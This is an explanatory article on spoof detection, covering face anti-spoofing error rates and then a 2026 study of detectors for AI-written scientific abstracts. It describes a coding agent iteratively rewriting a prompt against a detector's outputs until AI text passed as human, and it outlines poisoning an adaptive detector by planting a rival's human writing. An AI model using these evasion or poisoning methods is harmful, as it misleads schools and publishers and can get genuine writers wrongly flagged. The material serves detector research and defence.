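Written descriptions of live and spoofed faces made a large difference. In another test, a basic version of SLIP that used random noise in place of spoofs had an error rate of 34.43%, compared with 26.64% for a version trained on the descriptions and 15.71% for the full method. SLIP's advantage also depended on the training data. With a smaller set of training images, SAFAS did slightly better on new prints, with an error rate of 30.85% against SLIP's 31.29%.

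Even the best of these error rates would be too high for unlocking an account. On a standard benchmark of prints and replays, SLIP's ACER ranged from 13% to 23% across four tests. In one test, it accepted 12.4% of spoofs and refused 16.8% of genuine users. SLIP's error rate was 3.86% for silicone masks that cover the face and 19.77% for small "funny eye" glasses.

One-class detectors also tend to reject unfamiliar genuine inputs. *Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing* (2024) notes that they easily mistake a new camera or setting for an attack. *Use of in-the-wild images for anomaly detection in face anti-spoofing* (2020) applied MagNet's method, which rejects images that its model reproduces badly, to ordinary photographs of real faces, but finding a threshold that worked on a new collection remained difficult. Huang and colleagues chose their threshold with the Youden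 index, which a developer who has only live faces can't calculate because it finds the point that best separates two labelled groups.

### Disguised AI-written text

For a detector of AI-written text, a spoof is AI text that someone passes off as human writing. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested such detectors on abstracts of scientific papers. They asked a language model to rewrite human abstracts, then used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to develop a prompt that would disguise the results. Using only the detector's outputs, the agent revised its prompt repeatedly until the rewritten texts consistently passed as human.

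The commercial detector Pangram caught 96% of the ordinary AI abstracts but only 27.0% of the disguised ones. Its published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged almost no human abstracts in either test. Ren and colleagues' own detector, which adapts to the texts it receives, caught 93.3% of the disguised text.

The comparison isn't exact. Pangram classified whole abstracts because it isn't reliable on text as short as a single sentence, while the adaptive detector classified single sentences, which should be harder. But Pangram has to handle every kind of writing, and the adaptive detector was trained only on scientific abstracts.

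The adaptive detector starts with text that is known to be human and a batch of newly submitted text without labels. The batch may contain human writing, ordinary AI text and disguised AI text. In its ideal form, training looks for a classifier that

labels as little of the batch as possible "human", while labelling all the known human text "human"

The classifier has to keep accepting the human writing in the batch because it resembles the known human text, but it learns to reject the AI text, which lacks that resemblance. The method alternates between estimating the human share of the batch and retraining the classifier. If it estimates that 600 of 1,000 texts are human, it sets aside the 600 that look most human and trains on the other 400 as AI text. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

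The batch gives the detector examples of the disguise people are currently using, which a fixed detector lacks. Many texts that share a disguise form a recognisable group, even though each one may be hard to recognise alone. This works only while human and AI text differ. Ren and colleagues show that no classifier's average accuracy across the two classes can exceed (1 + D)/2, where D is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of human and AI text. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, so at D = 0.2 the limit is 60%.

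The team also ran a three-round contest in which the agent attacked each new detector. A conventional detector was retrained after every round on labelled examples of the earlier disguises. Retraining made the agent need more attempts, but in the last round the conventional detector caught only 49.2% of the AI text, compared with 99% for the adaptive detector. The adaptive detector's accuracy averaged 94.4% across AI and human text, so it wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. That would be a serious problem if a school or publisher acted on the result for a single sentence.

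A detector that isn't updated can miss text from new language models, even when nobody has tried to disguise it. Shortly after GPT 5.4 was released in March 2026, Ren and colleagues used it to generate abstracts, and Pangram flagged only 34.0% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted. An update in May greatly improved the result. Pangram had reported a detection rate of 99.5% for the same model, and the researchers suggest that text length or their prompt and data may explain the difference.

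Human writing also changes, which causes detectors to mistake it for AI text. A conventional detector trained on text from 2010 accepted 85.9% of human sentences from that year as human, but only 73.4% from 2020. An adaptive detector stayed close to 90%. For this test, Ren and colleagues reversed the method, using known AI text as the fixed class and letting the detector adapt to changes in human writing. The reversed version is worse at catching AI text.

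### Exploiting the adaptation

A detector that learns from submitted text gives attackers a new way to influence it. In Ren and colleagues' contest, the agent could rewrite AI text but did not plant other texts in the batch. The researchers kept the batch fixed while the agent searched for a rewrite that fooled the detector, then retrained the detector on a batch that included the rewritten text. They argue that a detector that keeps adapting would be even harder to attack, which is plausible if the attacker only rewrites text.

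Submitting large amounts of disguised AI text would probably backfire, because it would give the detector more examples to learn from. An attacker would do better to use a rare disguise, so that the batch contains little similar text. Ren and colleagues found that a fairly small amount of AI text in the batch was enough for good detection, but a single essay disguised in a unique way might leave the detector no group to find.

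Planting human text could do more harm. The detector treats writing in the batch as AI text if it differs from the known human examples. Someone could submit many human-written texts in an unusual style, such as a rival's published articles, and train the detector to flag that style. Adding similar writing to the known human examples would help, but the operator would first have to notice the problem and confirm that people wrote the texts. The reversed method would not fully solve the problem, because it relies on AI text staying the same, and an attacker can change that too.
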